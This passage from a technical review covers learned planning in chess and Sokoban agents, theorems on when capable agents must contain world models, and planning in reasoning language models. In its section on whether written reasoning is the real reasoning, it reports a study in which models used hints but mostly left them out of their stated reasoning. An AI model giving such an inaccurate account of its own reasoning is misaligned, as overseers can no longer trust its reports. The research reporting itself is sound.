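But the evidence depended heavily on the type of position. The head mattered most when the opponent recaptured immediately, and it mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate than in lines that did not. For two of the four patterns that a three-move line can follow, no single head had a strong effect. Leela may have many specialised ways of looking ahead instead of one general search. Cruz says he cannot tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

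Rui Lin and colleagues examined a newer Leela network, BT4, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They approximated its layers with simpler ones whose components, or features, are easier to interpret. For each candidate move, they identified the 100 features that most affected its probability. On average, the network's first and second choices shared only 7% of these features. The overlap was 1.6% when the first choice was clearly more probable and 8.4% when the two were about equally probable. BT4 thus assesses its candidates largely in parallel, with separate features for each.

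The network's design may partly explain this separation. BT4 computes each move's score from the square the piece leaves and the square it reaches, which encourages it to gather the relevant information at those squares. A network can also assess moves separately without following each to its consequences, though Lin and colleagues describe one position in which they found look-ahead like that reported by Jenner and colleagues.

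### Finding the right move and playing another

BT4 can also miss a checkmate in one move. In one position that Lin and colleagues studied, it gave White's checkmating queen move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Removing a white pawn that had no apparent connection with the checkmate raised the probability of the queen move to 91.7%. Deleting the internal feature that detected the pawn, while leaving the pawn on the board, had almost the same effect. The researchers attribute the mistake to BT4 giving too much weight to defence.

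Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found a pattern in such mistakes in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, a larger study of the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues had examined. They worked out which move the network would play if its later layers contributed nothing. In some puzzles, the right move ranked first at a middle layer but not in the final output. Using much the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" and 23,601 that the network solved.

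The network still looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles. The important squares were the same, and the head in layer 12 still carried information back from the third move. A probe could identify that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Most of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of the puzzles the network played a quiet move instead. In 97% of the puzzles, its value estimates were better after the right move than after the move it chose.

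Sandmann and colleagues suspected that late layers favour safe play. To test this, they altered the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The altered network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that the original network had failed, but failed 129 that the original had solved.

The preference for safety is usually sensible. When versions of the network played each other, the complete network was rated 598 points above the version that stopped one layer earlier. The last layer discards some correct sacrifices, but over whole games it evidently does much more good than harm.

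The training objective did not cause these mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's usual training search on the forgotten puzzles and found that it gave the right move 93% of its visits on average, so a network that imitated the search perfectly would have played that move. The actual network had learned some of the search's foresight and also a general rule about safety, and in these positions it followed the rule. Finding look-ahead inside a network therefore doesn't establish that the look-ahead determines its move.

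### Which conditions matter

Hubinger and colleagues had predicted that memory between steps and varied tasks would make learned search more likely. Sokoban and chess both have moves that cannot be undone, which may matter too. Researchers have tested some of these conditions much better than others.

| Condition | Networks that had it | What happened when researchers changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent layers | DRC | Evidence of planning also in a residual network on Sokoban |
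| Extra ticks before each move | DRC(3,3) | Evidence of planning also in DRC agents with one tick per move |
| Long training | DRC, Leela | In the DRC, signs of planning emerged within 50 to 70 million steps |
| Moves that cannot be undone | DRC, Leela | Not isolated; evidence of planning also in a DRC on Mini PacMan |
| Varied levels or positions | DRC, Leela | Performance tested with fewer levels, but not internal plans |
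| A planner's output as training data | Leela | Not isolated; the DRC plans without it |

Recurrence helps but is apparently not essential. Guez and colleagues compared ways of arranging the DRC's nine rounds of computation. Nine different layers, each used once, learned more slowly at first than three layers used three times, but ended up about as good. One layer used nine times did worse, though it also had far fewer weights. Both successful versions do enough computation in sequence, which can come from adding layers or from repeating them. Leela's transformer, which has 15 layers and no recurrence, is consistent with this.

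There is much less evidence on irreversible moves. In Mini PacMan, the player collects food in a maze while ghosts give chase, and can retrace most wrong turns. Signs of planning there suggest that Sokoban's traps are not necessary for planning to develop, but the two games differ in many other ways. A direct test would be to train the same network on a version of Sokoban in which the player can pull boxes as well as push them, and then look for path channels.

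Variety in training matters most to the theoretical argument, but its effect on planning hasn't been tested directly either. Guez and colleagues trained the DRC on smaller sets of levels and found that it still did well on new ones, but they were measuring how efficiently it learned, and nobody yet knew how to read its plans. Researchers could now repeat the experiment with a few dozen levels, a few thousand and a million, and probe each agent for plans. If the agent trained on a few dozen had no readable plans, that would support the claim that variety drives networks towards planning. If it did have them, the cause might be the network's grid-shaped memory, which makes routes easy to store and extend. Bush and colleagues call for work on how a network's design and its environment affect whether planning emerges, and say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic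 environment.

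## Theorems on when a capable policy must encode a world model, 2024 to 2026

Studies like those of the DRC and Leela examine one network at a time. A theorem can cover every agent that performs well enough, whatever its design or training, because it assumes only a level of performance and shows what knowledge that performance requires. Its conclusions therefore depend heavily on what performance it assumes.

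### Adapting to a changed environment

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, considered an agent that observes some facts about its environment, makes a single decision, and receives a payoff that may also depend on facts it cannot see. In one of their examples, a doctor who sorts patients by risk moves to a new ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but cannot experiment on the new patients before deciding.

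A causal model of such an environment specifies which variables directly influence which others, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. Unlike a table of correlations, it predicts the results of interventions. If a disease causes fever, curing the disease lowers the patient's temperature, but lowering the temperature doesn't cure the disease. The correlation between disease and fever doesn't show which causes which.

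Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent decides optimally after each of a large class of changes to its environment, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal model of everything that influences its payoff. These changes include fixing any variable at a value, shifting it, and making such changes at random. The only exceptions are environments whose probabilities cancel out exactly. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the reconstructed model may miss weak causal links, and its errors grow in proportion to the shortfall. They also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to decide well after such changes.

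The proof looks for the point at which a change in the environment makes the agent change its decision. Suppose an agent must guess whether an unseen patient has a disease, and wants to be right as often as possible. Some patients come from a ward where everyone has taken a certain drug, and a fraction θ of them are ill. The rest are known to be healthy. If the share of patients from the ward is q, the agent should switch its guess from "healthy" to "ill" when

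qθ = 0.5

If an agent switches at q = 0.625, we can infer that θ is 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. This value is the result of an intervention, giving everyone the drug, and the agent's policy had to encode it for the agent to switch at the right point.

The theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as classifying an image or estimating a risk. It therefore doesn't apply to Markov decision processes, where each action changes the next state, although Richens and Everitt expected that they could extend it.

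### Goals, depth and failure rate

A year later, Richens and colleagues proved a theorem about agents whose actions do change the environment. In *General agents contain world models*, they kept the environment fixed and varied the goal. They made five assumptions:

- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions;
- the agent always sees the true state;
- the transition probabilities never change;
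- some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other, a property that mathematicians call "communicating";
- the agent's policy is deterministic.

The agent receives a goal instead of rewards. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal puts several of these in order, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot may be told either to repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or to find an engineer and report the fault. Because either outcome counts as success, the robot has to judge which is more likely to work.

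The failure rate δ measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible policy. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest probability any policy could achieve. If the best policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The definition places no conditions on how the agent works.

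Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of such an agent determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

### Reading a probability from the agent's choices

In the proof, a researcher estimates the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ by giving the agent a goal with two alternatives. The agent presses one of two buttons, then tries the action ten times. Pressing the left-hand button commits it to reaching s′ at most k times, and pressing the right-hand button commits it to reaching s′ more than k times.

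Every state is reachable from every other, so a competent agent can always return to s for the next trial. It cannot influence how many trials lead to s′. The button is therefore its only real decision, and it should choose the more likely alternative. If the true probability is 0.3, the alternatives compare as follows:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
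| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than k |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | more than k |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | at most k |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most k |

The researcher raises k one step at a time and sees the agent switch at k = 3, which gives an estimate of 3/10. A perfect agent would switch there for any probability between about 0.26 and 0.36, and more trials would narrow the range. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole transition model. With 20 states and 5 actions, this means estimating 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities, each requiring about ten questions.

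An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late. With δ = 0.1, an agent could choose "at most 2" only if that outcome had a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.62 = 0.56. The probability is 0.38, so the agent has to switch at 3, as a perfect agent does. With δ = 0.5, the agent may choose wrongly at k = 2 or k = 3, because the worse alternative is still more than half as likely as the better one. It could then switch at 2, 3 or 4, giving estimates from 0.2 to 0.4.

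### How accurate the model must be

Each trial adds two sub-goals, one for taking the action in s and one for its result, and the button adds one more. Ten trials therefore require a goal of depth 21. For a transition with P = 0.5, where the bound on the error is widest, the formula gives:

| Depth n | Trials | Largest error, δ = 0.1 | Largest error, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
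| 101 | 50 | 0.075 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 500 | 0.024 | 0.071 |

An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible policy. If it reaches that level on goals of depth 1,001, its choices must encode the probability about as accurately as those of an agent with δ = 0.1 at depth 101. So even occasional success at long tasks requires accurate knowledge, provided the agent succeeds at least that often on every such goal.

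Richens and colleagues show that when δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster than this formula gives, as the sum of a term proportional to δ/√n and a term proportional to 1/n. For a perfect agent, δ is zero, so only the 1/n term remains.

### What the agent need not know

The bound allows an agent to be ignorant of rare events. If an event has probability P = 0.01, an agent with δ = 0.1 at depth 101 may be wrong about P by up to 0.015, which is more than P itself. The agent could therefore treat the event as impossible and still meet the required standard on every goal.

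The agent also doesn't have to know what causes what within a state. Suppose a state consists of two facts, X and Y, and X influences Y. An agent can achieve all its goals if it knows the probabilities of how each action changes the two together, and in almost every case those probabilities would fit equally well if Y influenced X. An agent that must also cope when someone changes X alone needs to know which fact influences the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments, the subject of the 2024 theorem, requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar environment.

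Agents that pursue only immediate goals need to know even less. A second theorem by Richens and colleagues covers goals that the next state must satisfy. For each state and target, an optimal agent only has to know which action is most likely to reach the target. Richens and colleagues prove that no bound on any single transition probability can be derived from the agent's choices.

For example, if every action has the same effects, all choices are equally good, so the same policy is optimal whether the chance of reaching a particular room is 1% or 99%. Even a constant policy is optimal here, just as a constant regulator can satisfy the good regulator theorem. An optimal agent's choice when pursuing an immediate goal can still show that going left is at least as likely as going right to reach the room, but not how likely either is.

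### Agents that broke the assumptions

Real agents do well at some goals and fail completely at others, so their worst-case failure rate is 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing about them. To test whether the procedure still works, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results in any state. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps. At every depth tested, the agents failed completely at some goals.

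They questioned the agents with a simplified version of the procedure. The average error in the recovered probabilities was:

| Goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Longer goals helped at first, but beyond a depth of 50 they made little difference, probably because the procedure had already recovered nearly everything the agents had learned. With 100 combinations of state and action, 10,000 steps give an average of 100 tries at each. Estimating a probability of 0.2 by counting results over 100 tries typically gives an error of about 0.03, which is close to the smallest errors in the table.

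However, the agents were model-based. Each learned an explicit model from its random steps and used it to decide how to pursue a goal. The procedure used only the agents' choices, so the experiment shows that those choices can reveal a model that is known to be there. It doesn't test whether a model-free agent would acquire one.

The procedure needs only the agent's choices, so someone could use it without access to the network's weights, which a linear probe requires. But it can miss knowledge that a probe would find. An agent with an excellent model but a poor planning method would choose badly, and the probabilities recovered from its choices could then be very inaccurate.

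### Randomised agents and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to policies that choose their actions partly at random and to agents that see only part of their environment's state. Many trained policies are random in this way, and few agents see the whole state.

A randomised agent can sometimes succeed without knowing the transition probabilities. The two alternatives in the ten-trial goal have probabilities that add up to 1, so an agent that tosses a coin to pick its button succeeds half the time, which is always at least half as often as the best policy. The transition probabilities are therefore guaranteed to be recoverable from a randomised agent only if its failure rate is below one half, whereas for a deterministic agent any rate below 1 is enough.

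Cifuentes's error bound for randomised agents also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but it is looser than the original bound. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, it gives 0.12 at depth 101, compared with 0.075 for the original, and 0.032 at depth 1,001, compared with 0.024.

More surprisingly, he shows that an agent's choice can reveal a transition probability even when the states are hidden from it. Suppose all states look the same to the agent, but its goals still refer to the true states. An optimal strategy for the ten-trial goal is to press the better button and then act at random, because the agent will eventually reach s and take the action there as many times as the goal requires. It will never know where it is or whether it has succeeded. But to press the better button it must know the probability that the action leads to s′, so its choice reveals that probability.

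Cifuentes calls this result counterintuitive. It depends on the agent having unlimited time, and he notes that it might fail if delay were penalised. It also depends on goals defined by states that the agent cannot see. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. He leaves open what an agent would have to know to achieve such goals in less extreme environments.

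He also reduced the set of goals that the proof needs. "At most three successes in ten trials" is a short phrase in English, but the formal goal has to list every order in which successes and failures could occur. Together, the two alternatives list all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 orders. Cifuentes used goals that list only two, a run of r successes or a run of s failures. If the transition has probability p, the best chances of completing these runs are

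pʳ and (1 − p)ˢ

For example, the agent may have to choose between one success and a run of failures. If p is 0.3, it should choose a run of three failures, which has a probability of 0.7³ ≈ 0.34, but not a run of four, which has a probability of 0.24. Those two choices show that p is between about 0.28 and 0.32. This range is narrower than the one from the ten-trial goals, even though these goals are less than half as deep.

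In general, the error for a deterministic agent shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n with these goals, which is eventually faster than 1/√n for any fixed failure rate between zero and one half. The theorem is therefore relevant to more agents, because an agent doesn't have to succeed at extremely complicated goals before its choices reveal a world model.

### Good performance on average

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaced the requirement to do well on every goal with a requirement to do well on average, as the experiment had suggested might be possible. His results cover randomised agents too. He treats each goal as a bet on whether something will happen after certain actions. If the event's probability differs from one half by m, and the agent makes the worse bet with probability w, the proportion of its possible success that it loses is

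regret = w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.8, so m is 0.3. An agent that bets the wrong way 10% of the time has a regret of 0.075. If the probability is 0.52, an agent that bets the wrong way every time has almost the same regret, 0.077. Low regret therefore proves that an agent knows which outcome is more likely only when one is clearly more likely than the other.

For fully observed environments, Nayebi proves that the transition probabilities can be approximately recovered from an agent with low average regret. But his error bound includes a term that is at least as large as the average regret and doesn't shrink as the goals get longer. Unlike Richens and colleagues' bound, it therefore allows a lasting error if the agent keeps making mistakes at the same rate.

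He also considers agents that cannot see the whole state, and defines their bets by what they will observe. Cifuentes had left the question open for goals of this kind. Different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations, so good bets don't generally reveal the hidden transition probabilities. But the agent does need memory to bet well. Suppose two corridors look identical, but the door at the end is usually locked in one and usually open in the other. An agent that reliably bets correctly on whether the door will open must remember which corridor it entered.

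Even perfect bets may reveal little about how likely an event is, because an agent should bet on the event whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi proves that this ambiguity can remain after every possible bet of this kind, since two environments with different probabilities can call for the same bets. To recover the probabilities, the researcher has to offer a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds. An agent that prefers the event to a 70% lottery but not to an 80% lottery treats the event's probability as somewhere between 70% and 80%.

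Nayebi concludes that what an agent must know depends on the tasks used to judge it. No theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between situations that its goals never test. This qualifies the word "general" in the title of Richens and colleagues' paper, where it describes agents that succeed at goals which together test every transition.

### Is there no model-free path?

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, because "learning a world model cannot be avoided". Whether this is true depends on what "model-free" describes.

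If "model-based" describes what a network has learned by the end of training, the theorem supports calling capable agents model-based. Under its assumptions, any agent that does well on long and varied goals must have a policy that contains information about what its actions lead to. This undermines one reason for preferring model-free methods, the hope that they avoid the difficulty of learning how the world works.

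If "model-free" describes the training method, the theorem doesn't rule out capable model-free agents. It places no conditions on training, so an agent trained only on rewards would acquire an implicit model if it became good enough at enough goals. Richens and colleagues suggest this as an explanation for abilities that large networks develop without specific training. They also see the theorem as a reason to build explicit models, but that follows only if learning a model directly is easier than acquiring one through practice at many tasks. Benchmark results, such as SimbaV2's lead over TD-MPC2, don't show that learning a model directly is generally easier.

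"Model-free" can also describe how an agent chooses its actions, and the theorem does not rule out agents that are model-free in this sense. Consider an agent that has stored one rule for the ten-trial goal, to press the right-hand button if k is 0, 1 or 2 and the left-hand button otherwise. If the true probability is 0.3, the rule always gives the better choice. A researcher can infer the probability from the rule, but the agent predicts nothing when it follows it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

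The theorem cannot distinguish a planner from a reactive network that makes all the same choices. The two have the same policy, and the proof uses only the agent's choices, so no refinement of the proof could remove this limit.

The number of goals grows extremely fast with depth, and no table could hold an answer for every one, so a defender of planning could appeal to the compression argument. That argument depends on training favouring short descriptions. The proof also requires answers only for the goals used to question the policy, and in a small environment a table could hold those answers.

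Those goals are also unusual because they are almost direct questions about transition probabilities, so it is not surprising that an agent has to know the probabilities to answer them well. Richens and colleagues reply in part with the maintenance robot, whose choice between repairing the machine and fetching an engineer also depends on comparing chances of success. They think many other sets of tasks would support the same conclusion, and propose looking for them. Until someone finds such sets among the tasks developers actually train agents on, it is hard to tell how many trained agents the theorem covers.

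The theorem doesn't cover a policy trained for one task. The proof depends on how the agent's choices change with the goal, and an agent with a single fixed goal gives only one set of choices. The policy networks of AlphaGo and Leela are trained only to win, and the DRC is trained only to put boxes on targets. The theorem still doesn't apply to them when their positions and levels vary widely, because it requires a variety of goals.

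The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that can practise before committing itself. The ten-trial goal makes the agent press a button before it has tried the action. If it could first try the action a hundred times, it could estimate the probability from those trials instead of having to know it in advance. Richens and colleagues accept that agents will need some learning of this kind in environments too complicated to model beforehand. Brooks's robots similarly relied on being able to act first and correct mistakes later.

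The assumption that every state can be reached from every other also rules out mistakes that cannot be undone. This weakens Richens and colleagues' argument about the evolution of world models, because that argument relies on the risk of death, which is irreversible. The theorem doesn't apply to chess, because pawns never move backwards, or to Sokoban, the puzzle that has given researchers their clearest evidence of learned planning.

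## Language models trained by reinforcement learning, 2022 to 2026

The theorem on general agents concerns policies that accept many goals. Large language models fit this description better than most trained systems, because they can be given goals in ordinary words. A language model is a network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Since 2022, developers have used reinforcement learning to turn these models into assistants, and then into agents that write software, browse websites and play games. Most published designs include no search procedure and no separate world model, so anything like planning in them has to come from training.

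### How a language model fits the definitions

A language model is a policy whose observation is the text so far and whose action is the next token. While it is only writing, the transition model is trivial, because the next state is the old text plus one token. Once it sends commands to a website or a game, the next state also depends on the environment's output, which the language model can predict only with knowledge it has learned.

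Developers usually train these models in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. If the text records actions and their results, the network can learn both a policy and a world model, as in the joint training that Zhu describes. For example, a network trained on logs of programmers' sessions learns a policy by predicting the next command and a world model by predicting the computer's reply. But as Zhu acknowledges, a network that predicts plausible text may still be wrong about unfamiliar actions or long sequences of actions.

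The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a grader scores it, and an update makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. This training is usually model-free, because the update uses only the answer and its score.

A trained language model that answers at once, without planning inside the network, is a reactive policy. If it first writes down several options, predicts the result of each and picks one, it is doing decision-time planning in its own output. Thinker did something similar, but its built-in world model supplied the predicted results, while a language model must write them itself.

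A search inside a network can run out of layers before it is finished. Writing also removes this obstacle, because the network runs through all its layers again for each new token and can use everything it has already written.

### Deliberation that grew under reward

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how such written reasoning can develop. The researchers gave a pretrained model problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and asked it to write out its reasoning before its answer. They rewarded it for a correct answer in the right format, but not for any particular way of reasoning. They called the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

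For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and the training program compared their rewards:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Ignoring the reward for format, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the right answers, including the reasoning before the result, more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

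During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It increasingly checked its steps and tried alternative approaches. At one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when reviewing its work.

The final DeepSeek-R1, which had further training to make its output readable and to make it useful for other tasks, wrote more for harder problems. On problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, it used fewer than 7,000 tokens for simple ones and more than 18,000 for the hardest. It solved 61.8% of them with an average of 8,793 tokens per problem, while GPT-4o, which usually answers directly, solved 24.7% with an average of 711. Using more tokens with GPT-4o did little to close the gap. On AIME 2024, taking the most common of 64 independent answers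 raised its score only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

The researchers also tried to build a planner directly. They split answers into smaller steps and ran MCTS over them, guided by a value network, as in AlphaGo. There were far more possible continuations than in chess, and when the researchers limited the number, the search got stuck on poor solutions. They also could not train a value network accurate enough for the system to keep improving. They caution that this failure does not show the approach cannot work, but in this case rewarding final answers led to more useful deliberation than a hand-built search.

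This deliberation drew partly on the pretraining data, which contained many worked solutions and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers think this exposure let the model produce plausible attempts, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones. The growth in answer length was also partly due to the researchers doubling the maximum length after 8,200 training steps, when answers became sharply longer.

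To test whether copied reasoning explained the improvement, the researchers trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model released before the first commercial reasoning models. After training, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard version of the same model. Copying from other reasoning models is therefore an unlikely explanation, although Qwen's training data presumably included solutions written by people. In the researchers' early attempts with other small models, the answers grew longer and more repetitive without becoming more accurate.

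In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues found that a pretrained model often solved at least as many problems as its reinforcement-trained version when both had enough attempts at each problem. On this evidence, much of the training makes good lines of reasoning more frequent rather than creating new ones. Similarly, self-play mostly reordered moves that the searchless Chessformer already rated as promising.

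Distillation also works for language models. DeepSeek's researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on examples generated with DeepSeek-R1, and it scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. The same base model scored 47.0% when it was trained by reinforcement learning instead. AlphaGo Zero's network learned only the conclusions of its search, but the distilled model also learned to write out the deliberation, so it still deliberates when it answers.

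### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

A model that tries one method in a derivation, reaches a contradiction and tries another is clearly searching. It is less clearly planning, because the steps of a proof do not act on an environment. A model playing a game fits the definition of decision-time planning better when it writes that a move would trap a piece and then chooses a different move.

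Even then, the written plan may not have determined the action. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints about the answer to questions for the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for DeepSeek-R1. When a model's answer showed that it had used the hint, Claude mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, so their written reasoning usually left out something that had decided the answer. The mismatch resembles Leela's forgotten puzzles, in which the network found the right move but played another.

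A model could answer most of the hinted questions without working through the steps. On a problem too long for a single pass, the model has to write down intermediate results to reach the answer. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence of planning when the model fails without it.

### Boards and maps inside text predictors

A model that plans in writing still needs accurate predictions, so it matters whether a text predictor learns how its world works. The best-known early evidence comes from Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip lines of their opponent's discs. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on the move lists of 20 million randomly generated games. The network received only the names of squares. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move about once in 10,000 times.

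Li and colleagues used a small non-linear probe to read the contents of each square from the network's activity, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they changed the activity as if a disc had flipped, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that a linear probe was enough if discs were labelled "mine" and "the opponent's" instead of black and white.

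The board state describes only the present, so finding it in the network does not by itself show a world model in the narrow sense. But the network had to compute which discs each move had flipped, so it had learned something about what moves do. It did not use this to win, because its training games were random and its only task was to predict legal moves.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues designed stricter tests in 2024. They trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, written as lists of turns. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, a network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. If they end at different intersections, it should distinguish the continuations that are possible from only one of them. The table below gives the results for networks trained on three kinds of route.

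| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds current intersection | Same place treated alike | Differences between places recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest routes with traffic noise | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random routes | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

Networks trained on the first two kinds of route almost never proposed an illegal turn, and their current location could usually be recovered with a probe. But their predictions did not fit any possible street map. The map Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the shortest-route network's predictions included streets that do not exist, some of which passed over others. Forcing a detour at 1% of turns reduced that network's success rate from nearly 100% to about two-thirds.

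Training on random routes produced a much more coherent map and far better handling of detours. This supports the idea that varied experience makes a world model more useful, since a driver who always takes the shortest route seldom needs to know what lies off it. But the network trained on random routes also saw far more routes, so variety may not fully explain the difference.

In 2025 Vafa and colleagues reported a similar failure in a transformer trained on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted positions almost perfectly, so they trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets. The law of gravity that best fitted its answers was nonsensical, and it changed with the set of solar systems they used. The results show that accurate prediction on familiar data is weak evidence that a network has learned a model that will still work when conditions change. They do not measure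 what a large reasoning model has learned, because the networks were small, specialised and trained only to predict.

### Planning a rhyme

A language model may also plan without writing the plan down. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They approximated parts of the network with interpretable features, much as Lin and colleagues did with Leela's network, and gave the model a first line ending in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote any of the second line.

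The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the feature for "rabbit", it wrote a different line that ended with "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line leading up to "green". The intended ending therefore influenced the words before it, which a probe alone could not have shown.

The model had at least two endings available, but the experiment does not show that it compared the lines they would lead to. The experiment also covers only one line of verse. Lindsey and colleagues write that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the examples may not be typical.

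Attempts to repeat the finding in other models have had mixed results. Jatin Nainani and colleagues (2025) found that Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model from Google, completed the same kind of poem without choosing the last word in advance. On programming tasks, it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even within one answer. Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen (2026) studied models from the Qwen3 family with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models planned more in a simple test, in which a model had to write "an" because it was about to write "accountant". In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

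Jim Maar and colleagues (2026), by contrast, report implicit planning in models with as few as a billion parameters. Changing a model's activity at the end of the first line altered both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the tests. Shifting towards words that sound like "light" requires less of a model than picking a particular word in advance and building the line around it.

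This kind of planning does not depend on reinforcement learning. Nainani and colleagues found it in a model that had only been pretrained, and further training refined it. Poets choose their rhymes in advance, so guessing the rhyme helps a network predict the rest of the line. Hubinger and colleagues had expected something similar. They listed the presence of people in the environment as a condition that makes learned search more likely.

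### Giving a language model a simulator

Developers can also add planning from outside the policy. Zhu distinguishes between using the world model as a separate simulator and training the policy itself to predict what its actions lead to. WebDreamer, an agent by Yu Gu and colleagues, takes the first approach. A language model proposes several actions on a website, describes what each would probably lead to, and scores the descriptions. The agent then takes the action with the best score. Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with an agent that acts immediately and with a tree search that actually visits the pages and goes back. All three used GPT-4o on the same website tasks.

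| Agent | Tasks completed | Time per task, relative to acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 17.6% | 1 |
| Simulates in words | 23.6% | 2 to 3 |
| Searches real pages | 26.2% | 9 to 12 |

Simulation provided most of the benefit of search in about a quarter of the time. It also works where real search is impossible, since an agent cannot buy something or send an email just to see what happens. The best of the three agents still failed about three-quarters of the tasks.

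When a simulator is made of text, its errors can go unnoticed. In 2025 Wolfgang Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model write the rules of a game as a computer program, which they could check against recorded play, and then ran Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) on the program. This agent matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves in nine of ten games, four of which the researchers had invented. Because the search can simulate moves by running the program, the language model does much of its work before play starts.

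Agents given a simulator do not always use it well. In 2026 Cheng Qian and colleagues offered generative world models as optional tools to agents that process images and text. Some agents used them in fewer than 1% of cases, and agents misused about 15% of the predictions. Performance sometimes fell by up to 5% when simulation was available. Qian and colleagues attribute this mainly to the agents' poor decisions about when to simulate and how to interpret the results. An agent trained by reward to use its model, as Thinker was, might do better.

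### LeCun's case for built-in world models

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks developers should build world models into agents from the start. In a 2022 position paper, he proposed an agent with a learned model of the world and a separate module that measures how undesirable a predicted state is. The agent would plan by looking for actions that lead to desirable states, and practice could later turn these plans into fast reactions. In his view, the model should predict an abstract summary of what comes next, because most of the detail in a video is unpredictable and irrelevant. He also thinks text contains too little information to teach a network how the physical world works.

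One of his arguments against language models is mathematical. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.001 and n = 8,793, the average length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on the competition problems, the formula gives a success rate of about one in 6,600. DeepSeek-R1 solved 61.8% of the problems. For the formula to fit that result, the model could make only about one fatal error in every 18,000 tokens. A better explanation is that many errors are not fatal, because the model goes back and corrects them. The formula still applies to irreversible actions in the world.

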